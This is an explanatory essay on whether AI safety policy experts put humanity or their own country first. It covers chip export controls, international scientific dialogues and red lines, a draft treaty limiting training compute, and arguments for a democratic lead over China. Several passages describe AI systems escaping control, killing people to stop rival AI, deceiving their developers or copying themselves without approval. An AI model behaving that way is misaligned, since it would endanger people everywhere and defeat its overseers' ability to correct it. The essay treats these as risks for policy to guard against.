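# Humanity or the Nation: The Competing Loyalties of AI Safety Policy Experts

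## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI safety policy experts are the researchers, analysts, officials and laboratory leaders who advise on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Experts who share this worry still give different advice. For example, two experts in Washington might think loss of control equally likely. One might urge the government to negotiate a global agreement, including China, that would set common limits on every country's most powerful AI systems. The other might urge it to tighten controls on the computer chips that China can buy, so that American developers stay far enough ahead to be careful.

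The two experts could disagree for several reasons. Perhaps the one who wants an agreement is thinking of people everywhere and the one who wants chip controls is thinking of Americans. Perhaps both are thinking of people everywhere but disagree about whether China would keep its word. Or perhaps one of them has learnt which arguments get a hearing in Washington. The reason matters because evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement between experts who share a purpose, but it may never do so if they serve different people.

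### Chips, export controls and China

Developers train and run advanced AI on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best. Because chips are physical goods, a government can stop them at the border more easily than it can stop ideas. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment that makes them, to certain countries, mainly China.

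The United States introduced such controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that Chinese companies adapted by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and running their models there. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The exact shares deserve little weight because they are forecasts that Singh took from another news outlet.

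On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close the route. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries to identify their end users, and adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ETV Bharat reports that the rule took effect at once, but Singh gives the start date as 19 November. President Trump left for Asia on the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

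ETV Bharat explains the American ban on selling China the most advanced chips as an attempt to keep an edge in the AI rivalry, and does not mention loss of control. Some supporters of the ban simply want to win, while some safety experts support it because they think a lead would leave room for caution. A lead is the time or capability by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's.

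### Who the experts are

The experts work in laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, think tanks, government institutes that test AI systems, universities and campaign groups. No licence or degree distinguishes them from other people with opinions about AI. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought the community could not be precisely defined and described it as a fluid group with shared concerns. Frazier says many members joined through effective altruism, a movement that took shape at Oxford in the 2010s. The movement first sought to bring more reasoning to philanthropy and later studied threats to humankind's long-term survival.

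Frazier noted that officials in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had taken up the group's concerns, and he took this as a reason not to think the group serves nationalistic aims. The inference is weak because all four are democratic and allied with one another. The same pattern would also fit a network that wants democracies to stay ahead of China.

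### What makes experts an epistemic community

Political scientists have a name for a network of experts that holds together well enough to steer governments: an epistemic community. The concept owes its fame to a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, as Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out, and the usual definition comes from the issue's opening article. There Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, described a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

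- Principled beliefs, which are beliefs about what is right or worth protecting and give members a reason to act. "Every life counts equally" is a principled belief, and so is "my first duty is to my own country".
- Causal beliefs, about what leads to what. Whether a technological lead makes AI safer is a question for causal beliefs.
- Notions of validity, the criteria that members set among themselves for weighing and accepting knowledge. AI safety experts would have to agree, for instance, on how much a laboratory test of an AI system can prove.
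- A policy enterprise, a set of common practices for working on certain problems, "presumably out of the conviction that human welfare will be enhanced".

Haas used principled and causal beliefs to tell epistemic communities from the other groups that try to sway policy.

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
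| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and their coalitions |

If AI safety experts agree about how AI systems might escape control but not about whom they are protecting, they would count as a discipline or profession, as economists do in Haas's example. Haas considered economists as a whole a profession, but noted that a subgroup such as the Keynesians can form an epistemic community within it. AI safety could likewise be one profession containing two or three epistemic communities. The definition of an epistemic community leaves open how closely members' principled beliefs must match, and Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described even the nuclear arms control community as several factions with common ground.

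Haas thought that officials want experts to interpret facts as well as supply them when they are uncertain, especially after a crisis. Experts tell officials what causes what and how one problem affects another. They can also help a government work out its interests, and they narrow the options by explaining which ones cannot work. At each of these steps, whom an expert thinks the policy is for can change the advice. An expert who puts Americans first may tell the White House that an agreement with China is against the national interest, while a colleague with the same test results and forecasts may say that the national interest lies in avoiding a disaster for everyone. Haas also expected principled beliefs to make experts less likely to change their advice to help their careers or please senior officials.

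He traced the solidarity of these communities to "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment", and so took for granted much of what the two experts in Washington may be arguing about. He did allow for national communities that direct their work at a single country. Later research is of limited help because, as Cross complains, most of it focused narrowly on groups of scientists, and AI safety policy also involves many lawyers, officials and campaigners.

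### Equal concern and partiality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), all cosmopolitan views share the core idea that human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that people owe equal concern to all human beings, whatever their country. Political cosmopolitanism is about institutions, and its supporters range from those who want a world state to those who want a few international bodies with narrow tasks. Kant favoured a voluntary league of states with no power to coerce its members. Very few cosmopolitans of any kind defend a world state.

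Support for world institutions is poor evidence that someone cares equally about all people. A moral cosmopolitan can oppose a global AI agreement because they think nobody could enforce it, and someone who cares only about Americans can support one because an AI system beyond human control might kill Americans along with everyone else.

Equal concern for everyone is also compatible with working for one country. The Stoics thought that nobody can serve all human beings equally well, and that people should look for the place where their service does the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Socrates may have stayed in Athens because its freedom of speech let him do more for people in general than he could have done by traveling. By that standard, an analyst who spends a career at the Pentagon could be a cosmopolitan. Cosmopolitans disagree, however, about the duty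 to help. Strict cosmopolitans hold that it is no stronger toward compatriots than toward anyone else, while moderate cosmopolitans accept a duty to everyone and add special duties to compatriots.

Partiality to compatriots means giving their interests extra weight, and its defenders think compatriots owe it to one another. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) calls such duties associative. People have them towards family, friends, colleagues or fellow citizens because of their relationship, in addition to what they owe everyone.

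The main philosophical defence of special duties to compatriots begins with the claim that some relationships are valuable in their own right, and that owing something to the other person is part of having such a relationship. Two people who felt no special duty to each other, for example, would hardly be friends. Defenders argue that nations can be groups bound by such relationships, because their members keep up a common life that they value for its own sake. On this view, if a nation is not inherently unjust, its members owe one another more than they owe strangers. Defenders usually add that citizens must still weigh duties to compatriots against everyone's human rights and against fairness to foreigners.

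Critics reply that nobody can acquire a duty just by belonging to a group. Scheffler, who neither defends nor disputes associative duties in this lecture, calls this the voluntarist objection and points out that it would rule out many duties. Children do not choose their parents, yet most people think that children and parents owe each other a great deal. Other critics accept the special duties but deny that nationality grounds them. If each state looks after its own people because that is a workable way to look after everybody, its partiality is a means of showing equal concern for all.

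How much partiality permits is a separate question, and it may be the more important one for AI. According to Scheffler, ordinary morality holds that people should make greater sacrifices for an associate than for a stranger, and should often help the associate first when they cannot help both. The claim that someone may harm a stranger to help an associate is more controversial. A policy that protects one country but makes a worldwide accident more likely is one of the controversial cases, because it exposes foreigners to a new danger to make other people safer.

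Two experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about a policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Both believe that the policy would cut by 2 percentage points the chance that a foreign power ruins their country of 300 million people, and would raise by half a percentage point the chance that an AI accident ruins a world of 8 billion. In expectation, the policy saves 6 million compatriots from the foreign power but adds 40 million victims of an accident, 1.5 million of them compatriots. The net effect is 4.5 million fewer victims among compatriots and 38.5 million more among foreigners. An expert who counts everyone equally rejects the policy. An expert who gives each compatriot *w* times the weight of a foreigner supports it if 4.5*w* > 38.5, or *w* is above about 8.6.

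If the experts keep their values but believe instead that the policy does not affect the chance of an accident, they will both support it, whatever weight they give to compatriots.

### Values, causal beliefs and choice of words

Experts may give different advice because they have different final values, disagree about what will work, or choose different words for their audiences. A final value is something a person wants for its own sake. A dispute about chips can come from any of these three differences, so the later sections distinguish between them throughout.

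Cosmopolitans judge AI risk by its effect on all people equally, whatever their country. People who hold the national-interest position think AI safety matters first because it protects their own country. The two positions differ in their final values. The democratic-lead position, which holds that a good outcome for the world requires democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, is harder to classify. Its stated aim is the good of the world, which any cosmopolitan shares. It differs from the cosmopolitan position mostly in a causal belief about what would happen if authoritarian states took the lead, though some of its supporters surely also value democracy, or their own democracy, for its own sake.

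Causal beliefs should change in response to evidence. Haas used this to distinguish epistemic communities from interest groups. If findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue. A similar test for an individual is to ask an expert who wants chip controls what they would advise if a longer lead turned out to bring no extra caution. If they would drop the controls, their aim was safety, but if they would keep them because they keep America strong, they had a different aim, or at least a second one.

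What experts say is the least reliable guide to their loyalties. An expert may speak of humanity at the United Nations and of the rivalry with China before a congressional committee without changing their beliefs. This need not be dishonest, since a danger to everyone is also a danger to Americans.

An older survey shows how hard it can be to infer people's values from their answers. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage thirteen AI problems carefully. On a scale from 0 to 3, most problems scored around 2.5. Reducing the risks of US-China competition scored lowest, at 1.77, while the American public gave it 2.52. The researchers put a fair amount of trust in the European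 Union (1.98) and the United Nations (1.74) to shape AI in the public interest, and little in the militaries of the countries where they worked.

These figures are weak evidence of a cosmopolitan profession. They come from 524 technical researchers, not policy experts, who made up 17% of those approached and answered three years before the chip controls began. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the score may be low because respondents thought the risks of US-China competition were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. That doubt would be a causal belief, and it would leave open whether the respondents cared more about their own countries or about the world.

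## The case for treating AI risk as a threat to humanity as a whole

The cosmopolitan case for governing AI by international agreement has four steps:

1. AI systems beyond human control would harm people everywhere, whichever country built them.
2. Most of the people in danger never agreed to the risk and have no say in it.
3. No country's people count for more than any other's.
4. Decisions about the most dangerous AI should therefore answer to everyone, and states should make them by agreement.

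The claim about harm is a causal belief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI systems much more capable than people might cause human extinction. The systems might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building competing AI systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The victims' nationality would make no difference in either case.

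The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, in Berkeley, have urged governments to treat AI risk as a threat to humanity as a whole. Both signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a meeting between Western and Chinese scientists and warns of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Bengio writes on the website of AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, that the current race poses major risks and that "we urgently need international collaboration to address them".

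The claim about consent rests on how few countries build the most powerful systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's figures for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The United States has roughly 75% of their computing power and China has 15%. All other countries, where nearly four in five people live, share the remaining 10%.

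Consent also counts against stopping AI, because people with illnesses that AI might help cure have not agreed to wait. Cosmopolitans can answer that endangering strangers is worse than withholding a benefit from them, and that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. On this view, the lack of consent matters most when the possible harm is very large and cannot be reversed.

The last step depends on the other three and on another causal belief, that states would make such an agreement and mostly keep it.

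Supporters of international agreement differ about what states should agree on. Some want scientists to keep talking and sharing research across borders, some want a treaty that stops the most dangerous development, and others want to work through the United Nations.

### Scientists' dialogue across borders

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Russell convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre Russell founded, the participants wanted governments to register powerful AI models and require independent audits of their developers. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and to show regulators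 that a system would not cross certain red lines. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

Five months later the group met in Beijing and proposed what the red lines should be. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
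- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

National regulators would enforce these lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, which would give the proposal some force without a world government.

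In Venice in September 2024, the signatories called AI safety a global public good. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. IDAIS therefore asked states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over AI capabilities. The signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and research into ways for states to check one another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants discussed evidence that existing AI systems deceive their developers, and took their proposals to senior Chinese officials.

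The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, shifted its emphasis to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, which the signatories asked states to recognise as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected criminals and other non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, which Tsinghua University also published, assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. It calls for capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It mentions loss of control only as a later danger. An expert who puts their own country first could easily sign the London declaration, because a government can want to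 stop hackers from shutting down its hospitals without caring about hospitals abroad.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, aims to identify technical safety research that experts broadly agree is valuable. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the 2025 edition reflects the priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. It covered methods for assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

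Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. The more than 100 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all taking part as individuals. The 2026 edition bases its case for cooperation mostly on mutual interest. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people anywhere can copy them and nobody can recall them, so every country gains from research on making such models safe. Casper and Mindermann think much of this research can be shared at "little to no competitive cost", except for sensitive intellectual property.

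The consensus also stresses that it is "not a policy document". It is good evidence that experts in rival companies and countries share causal beliefs about how AI goes wrong, and perhaps criteria for testing it, but contributors gave up nothing by taking part, so it doesn't do much to show that they share principled beliefs. Under Haas's definitions, a group that agrees only on these points is a profession. The IDAIS signatories are closer to an epistemic community because they also agree on a policy.

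### A binding limit on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a full draft treaty to show how the prohibition demanded in a 2025 open statement could work in practice.

Their treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI system. Developers could train freely with up to 10²² arithmetic operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go beyond 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems.

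States would verify compliance mainly by monitoring AI chips. They would locate existing chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and place large collections under inspection. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Better algorithms can make up for less computation, so states would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research.

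The treaty has to cover every country because otherwise someone outside it would continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

Supporters of the treaty think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, about 34 million of them American. Anyone who accepts the 10% figure can support the treaty for the sake of Americans alone, so the argument depends far more on the chance of extinction than on how much weight foreigners' lives are given.

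The treaty also falls short of the cosmopolitan ideal because it would not be accountable to everyone it protects. The United States and China would be the initial members of its executive council, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have the power to change the terms, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. An Indonesian farmer might be much safer under this arrangement but would have no more say than before.

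Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will does not yet exist.

Deciding how such a treaty should end is harder than it seems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier weapons and environmental agreements handle termination, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. For AI, one option is to let a council of safety experts decide when the danger has fallen far enough to end the treaty. But the council might worry most about rogue AI while a government worries about mass unemployment, or the government might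 be willing to accept more risk than the council. States that foresee such disputes may refuse to sign.

Finke recommends a fixed period of limits instead. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for resuming development, and a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. It is meant to let the signatories stay ahead if a country outside the treaty starts to build, so the proposal still relies partly on keeping a lead.

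### Governance through the United Nations

The United Nations comes closest to giving everyone a say. In July 2026 all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to shape AI for the good of humanity. A 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence.

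The dialogue has no power to limit anyone's AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

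The consultations before Geneva also showed that governments do not share the priorities of AI safety experts. Governments ranked building their own capacity to use and develop AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A cosmopolitan cannot dismiss this, because giving everyone equal consideration includes considering what people in poorer countries ask for. However, governments may misjudge what their people need.

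### Nationalism and the security dilemma

Nathan J. Robinson makes a more combative case for the United Nations in his 2026 Current Affairs essay, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*. He is answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants an alliance of democracies to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. Robinson suspects that Amodei has a financial interest in exaggerating what AI can do. But he argues that if AI is anywhere near as dangerous as its makers believe, an arms race is the worst way to develop it.

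Robinson's main reason is the security dilemma. When one state arms itself for defence, its rival cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence and arms itself too. The first state takes this as proof of hostile intent and builds more. Both can end up in a war neither wanted. He compares Amodei's proposed alliance to the blocs of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes such a spiral in AI. The United States restricted chip sales to China. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each side can cite the other's measures to justify the next round. The fund is weaker evidence of a spiral than the export restrictions because, by Werner's account, it was the third of its kind in a decade, so China already wanted its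 own chips before the American controls of 2022.

The security dilemma also explains less if one side really wants to dominate. An aggressive government would not calm down if its rival showed restraint, and might exploit that restraint. So Robinson has to show that China is not that sort of government.

Robinson argues that whether a country is autocratic concerns how it treats its own people, and that other countries should instead ask whether it is aggressive, meaning that it threatens people beyond its borders. He thinks the United States is far more aggressive than China, citing Vietnam, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland. He concludes that the United States can and should work with China, and that American support would give international law the force it lacks.

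The distinction is useful, but Robinson's use of it has problems. A state's record may not predict what it would do with the much greater power that a large lead in AI would give it. Robinson also leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force. And the test seems inconsistent with cosmopolitanism. Robinson calls AI-enabled repression in China disturbing, but sees no reason for Americans to fear it unless China threatens them. Someone who counts Chinese people equally would treat their repression as a large part of what is at stake. On this one point Amodei is more cosmopolitan than Robinson, because he worries about what the Chinese government could do to its own citizens.

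Experts can also accept the security dilemma without being cosmopolitans. Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and does not want China to reach parity. But she favours cooperation because she thinks talk of a race makes a cornered China more likely to attack Taiwan or disrupt chip production.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that no authority can force the great powers to keep an agreement. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that UN efforts will have limited impact as long as the main AI cyber powers refuse meaningful constraints. Finke, who favours an agreement, assumes that without new technology a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

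Supporters reply that treaties have never depended on a world authority. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to enforce the treaty they propose with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting other countries' attempts to build superintelligence. Finke describes a possible future in which states hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and each can halt the others' development by withholding its key, but does not count on it.

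Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities. Finke says they accepted this intrusion because they strongly believed in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The precedent is mixed, because North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty and built nuclear weapons. The precedent also suggests that leaders must be afraid before they accept inspection.

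MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials as evidence that an agreement on AI is possible. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* adds that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI a few months earlier, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But DigiChina doubts that he meant what safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI. Two governments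 could therefore promise to keep AI under human control but mean different things by it.

Using force to enforce an agreement also weakens the appeal to consent. If the United States and China sabotaged a data centre in a country that never signed, they would be imposing their judgement on people who had no vote in either country. Cosmopolitans could argue that the attack protected everyone, but not that everyone had agreed to it.

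A more political objection is that people who speak for humanity may be serving themselves. Werner points out that leading AI companies first promised benefits for all of humanity and later spoke of rivalry with China, and argues that the later message helps them win government support and shape regulation. The earlier promises may have been no more sincere. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott argues that Western institutions, companies and policymakers shape most of the discussion of AI and marginalise everyone else. This criticism partly applies to the IDAIS signatories up to 2025, who include many Chinese scientists but almost nobody who works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

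Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for scientific dialogue because it can continue while governments quarrel. But it warns that some scientists bring political bias to their work and that policymakers can co-opt their expertise.

Cosmopolitans can reply that a self-interested speaker may still be right. Bengio's reasons for thinking that an uncontrolled AI would endanger Kenyans do not depend on whether any Kenyans were at the meeting. Their absence matters more when experts propose remedies, because halting AI, sharing it and testing it would burden people differently. One rough check on the sincerity of a proposal's supporters is how much it would hurt their own interests. When researchers employed by AI companies sign a demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, they are at least asking for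 something their employers might dislike.

Finally, agreements among states may reflect only the views of governments. When the Chinese government signs a treaty, people in China have not meaningfully consented to it. The dialogues between scientists have a milder version of this problem, since their Chinese participants include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and staff of a government research academy.

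One reply is that a treaty can protect people who had no part in making it. Soviet citizens could not vote their leaders out, yet they gained as much as Americans did from agreements that made nuclear war less likely. Another is that democratic governments do not represent foreigners either. An American president answers to American voters, and an AI accident in California could kill people in Lagos who have no more influence over the American government than over the Chinese one. If legitimacy depends on consent, a democracy's unilateral decisions lack it for most of the world.

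These replies support making agreements with authoritarian governments, but some agreements could still endanger the people living under those governments. A state that can locate every large collection of chips and monitor researchers could use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some ways to gain authoritarian power, though they think the current race creates more.

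## The case for keeping democracies in the lead

Cosmopolitans who want a treaty mostly fear AI that nobody controls. People who hold the democratic-lead position share that fear, but they also fear AI that does exactly what a dictator tells it to. They worry most about China's government.

Two former OpenAI employees shaped most of the argument for a democratic lead. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after he left the company. He thought AI could match people at almost all intellectual work by 2027 and far surpass them soon afterwards. He expected the first country to reach that point to gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to reach it before China. He also thought that with a comfortable lead, they could give up part of it if necessary to make AI safe. In *The Hopium Wars*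 (Tegmark, 2024), the MIT researcher Max Tegmark called the essay influential but rejected its strategy.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the strategy an entente. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by developing it quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior. It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

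### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), argues that powerful AI would remove this limit. A government could have AI read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with it, including some who never said so openly. It could send armed drones to follow citizens and use AI companions to talk them into loyalty over months or years. Amodei thinks such a government would be extremely difficult to overthrow. It might also be able to conquer other countries if its AI were much better than theirs.

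Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites the Chinese Communist Party's rule in Xinjiang as an early case of AI-enabled repression. State security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Anthropic expects better AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

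How this danger compares with loss of control depends partly on a piece of arithmetic that a commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote out. A dictator can only use AI to stay in power if people can control AI in the first place. So:

P(lasting dictatorship) = P(people keep control of AI) × P(lasting dictatorship, if they keep control)

Suppose two experts both see a 50% chance of a lasting dictatorship if people keep control of AI. The first is 90% confident that people will keep control, so she puts the chance of a lasting dictatorship at 45% and the chance of losing control at 10%. The second is only 20% confident, so he puts dictatorship at 10% and loss of control at 80%. Even if they hate dictatorship equally, she has good reason to care most about which country leads, while he has good reason to care most about stopping AI development.

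The argument about enforcers applies to democracies too. Amodei points out that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. To single out China, he must also show that its government is more likely to use AI this way and that democracies can restrain themselves. China's record supports the first claim, but the second is less certain, and Amodei himself says that some democratic safeguards are already eroding.

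### What the first builder gains

Amodei and Anthropic argue that it matters who builds powerful AI first, partly because AI helps to build better AI, so a small lead might grow. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that if China could get millions of advanced chips, China and the United States would both have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead overall by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

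The other reason is that the leader's technology spreads. Anthropic expects the political system that produces the best AI to shape the rules for using it, because other countries will build their economies on that AI and join the coalition behind it. So the company cares about how widely countries adopt American AI as well as how capable it is.

Anthropic's best example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses.

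The example shows that being first can bring an advantage for a few months, but it is much weaker evidence that the leader gets to set the rules. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

There is also some tension in how Anthropic describes the competition. It dislikes the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. But it says that democracies may be able to lock in their lead if they act soon, and that 2026 may turn out to have been the breakaway year. If an early lead does compound, there is something close to a finish line, which gives China a strong reason to hurry.

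### A lead to spend on safety

Anthropic argues that a close race makes AI more dangerous. If Chinese companies are only just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments on both sides will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

In Amodei's version of the plan, democracies deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, which slows it by a few years. Democracies can then use some of that time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He doesn't think the delay could last longer, because China will eventually make its own chips.

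The plan therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. Early in 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), put the chance of what Amodei calls powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%. If powerful AI takes until the late 2030s, China may have caught up in chips by then, and the controls would do little to keep democracies ahead when it arrives. Amodei would keep the controls anyway, because he thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does, so selling it chips in the meantime would only help it.

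American companies also race against one another, which is a bigger gap in the plan. A two-year lead over China gives Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI. Amodei answers that democracies can manage the race among their own companies through law and industry standards. At first he mostly wanted laws that made developers disclose what they were doing. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation like that for cars, airplanes and drugs.

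Chip controls need domestic regulation to make AI safer. Without any rules for American developers, the controls would create a lead but no obvious way to ensure that developers use it to work more carefully. An expert who supports the controls but opposes all such rules might have other good reasons for wanting a lead, but safety could hardly be the main one.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, and it wants the American government to keep chips from them, promote American AI abroad and punish distillation attacks. In these attacks, Anthropic says, Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic's figures may still be right, but they need more checking than figures from a source without a commercial interest.

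The central figure is a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks democracies might secure by 2028 if they enforce chip controls properly and stop distillation. It put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. Anthropic bases its optimism on computing power:

- Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans.
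- With tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to another study.

The two estimates measure different things, so they aren't necessarily inconsistent, even though 4% implies a ratio of 25 to 1. The first compares what two companies make, while the second compares what two countries can use, wherever the chips come from. Neither estimate shows how many months of lead the extra computing power would bring, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it gets from computing power to months.

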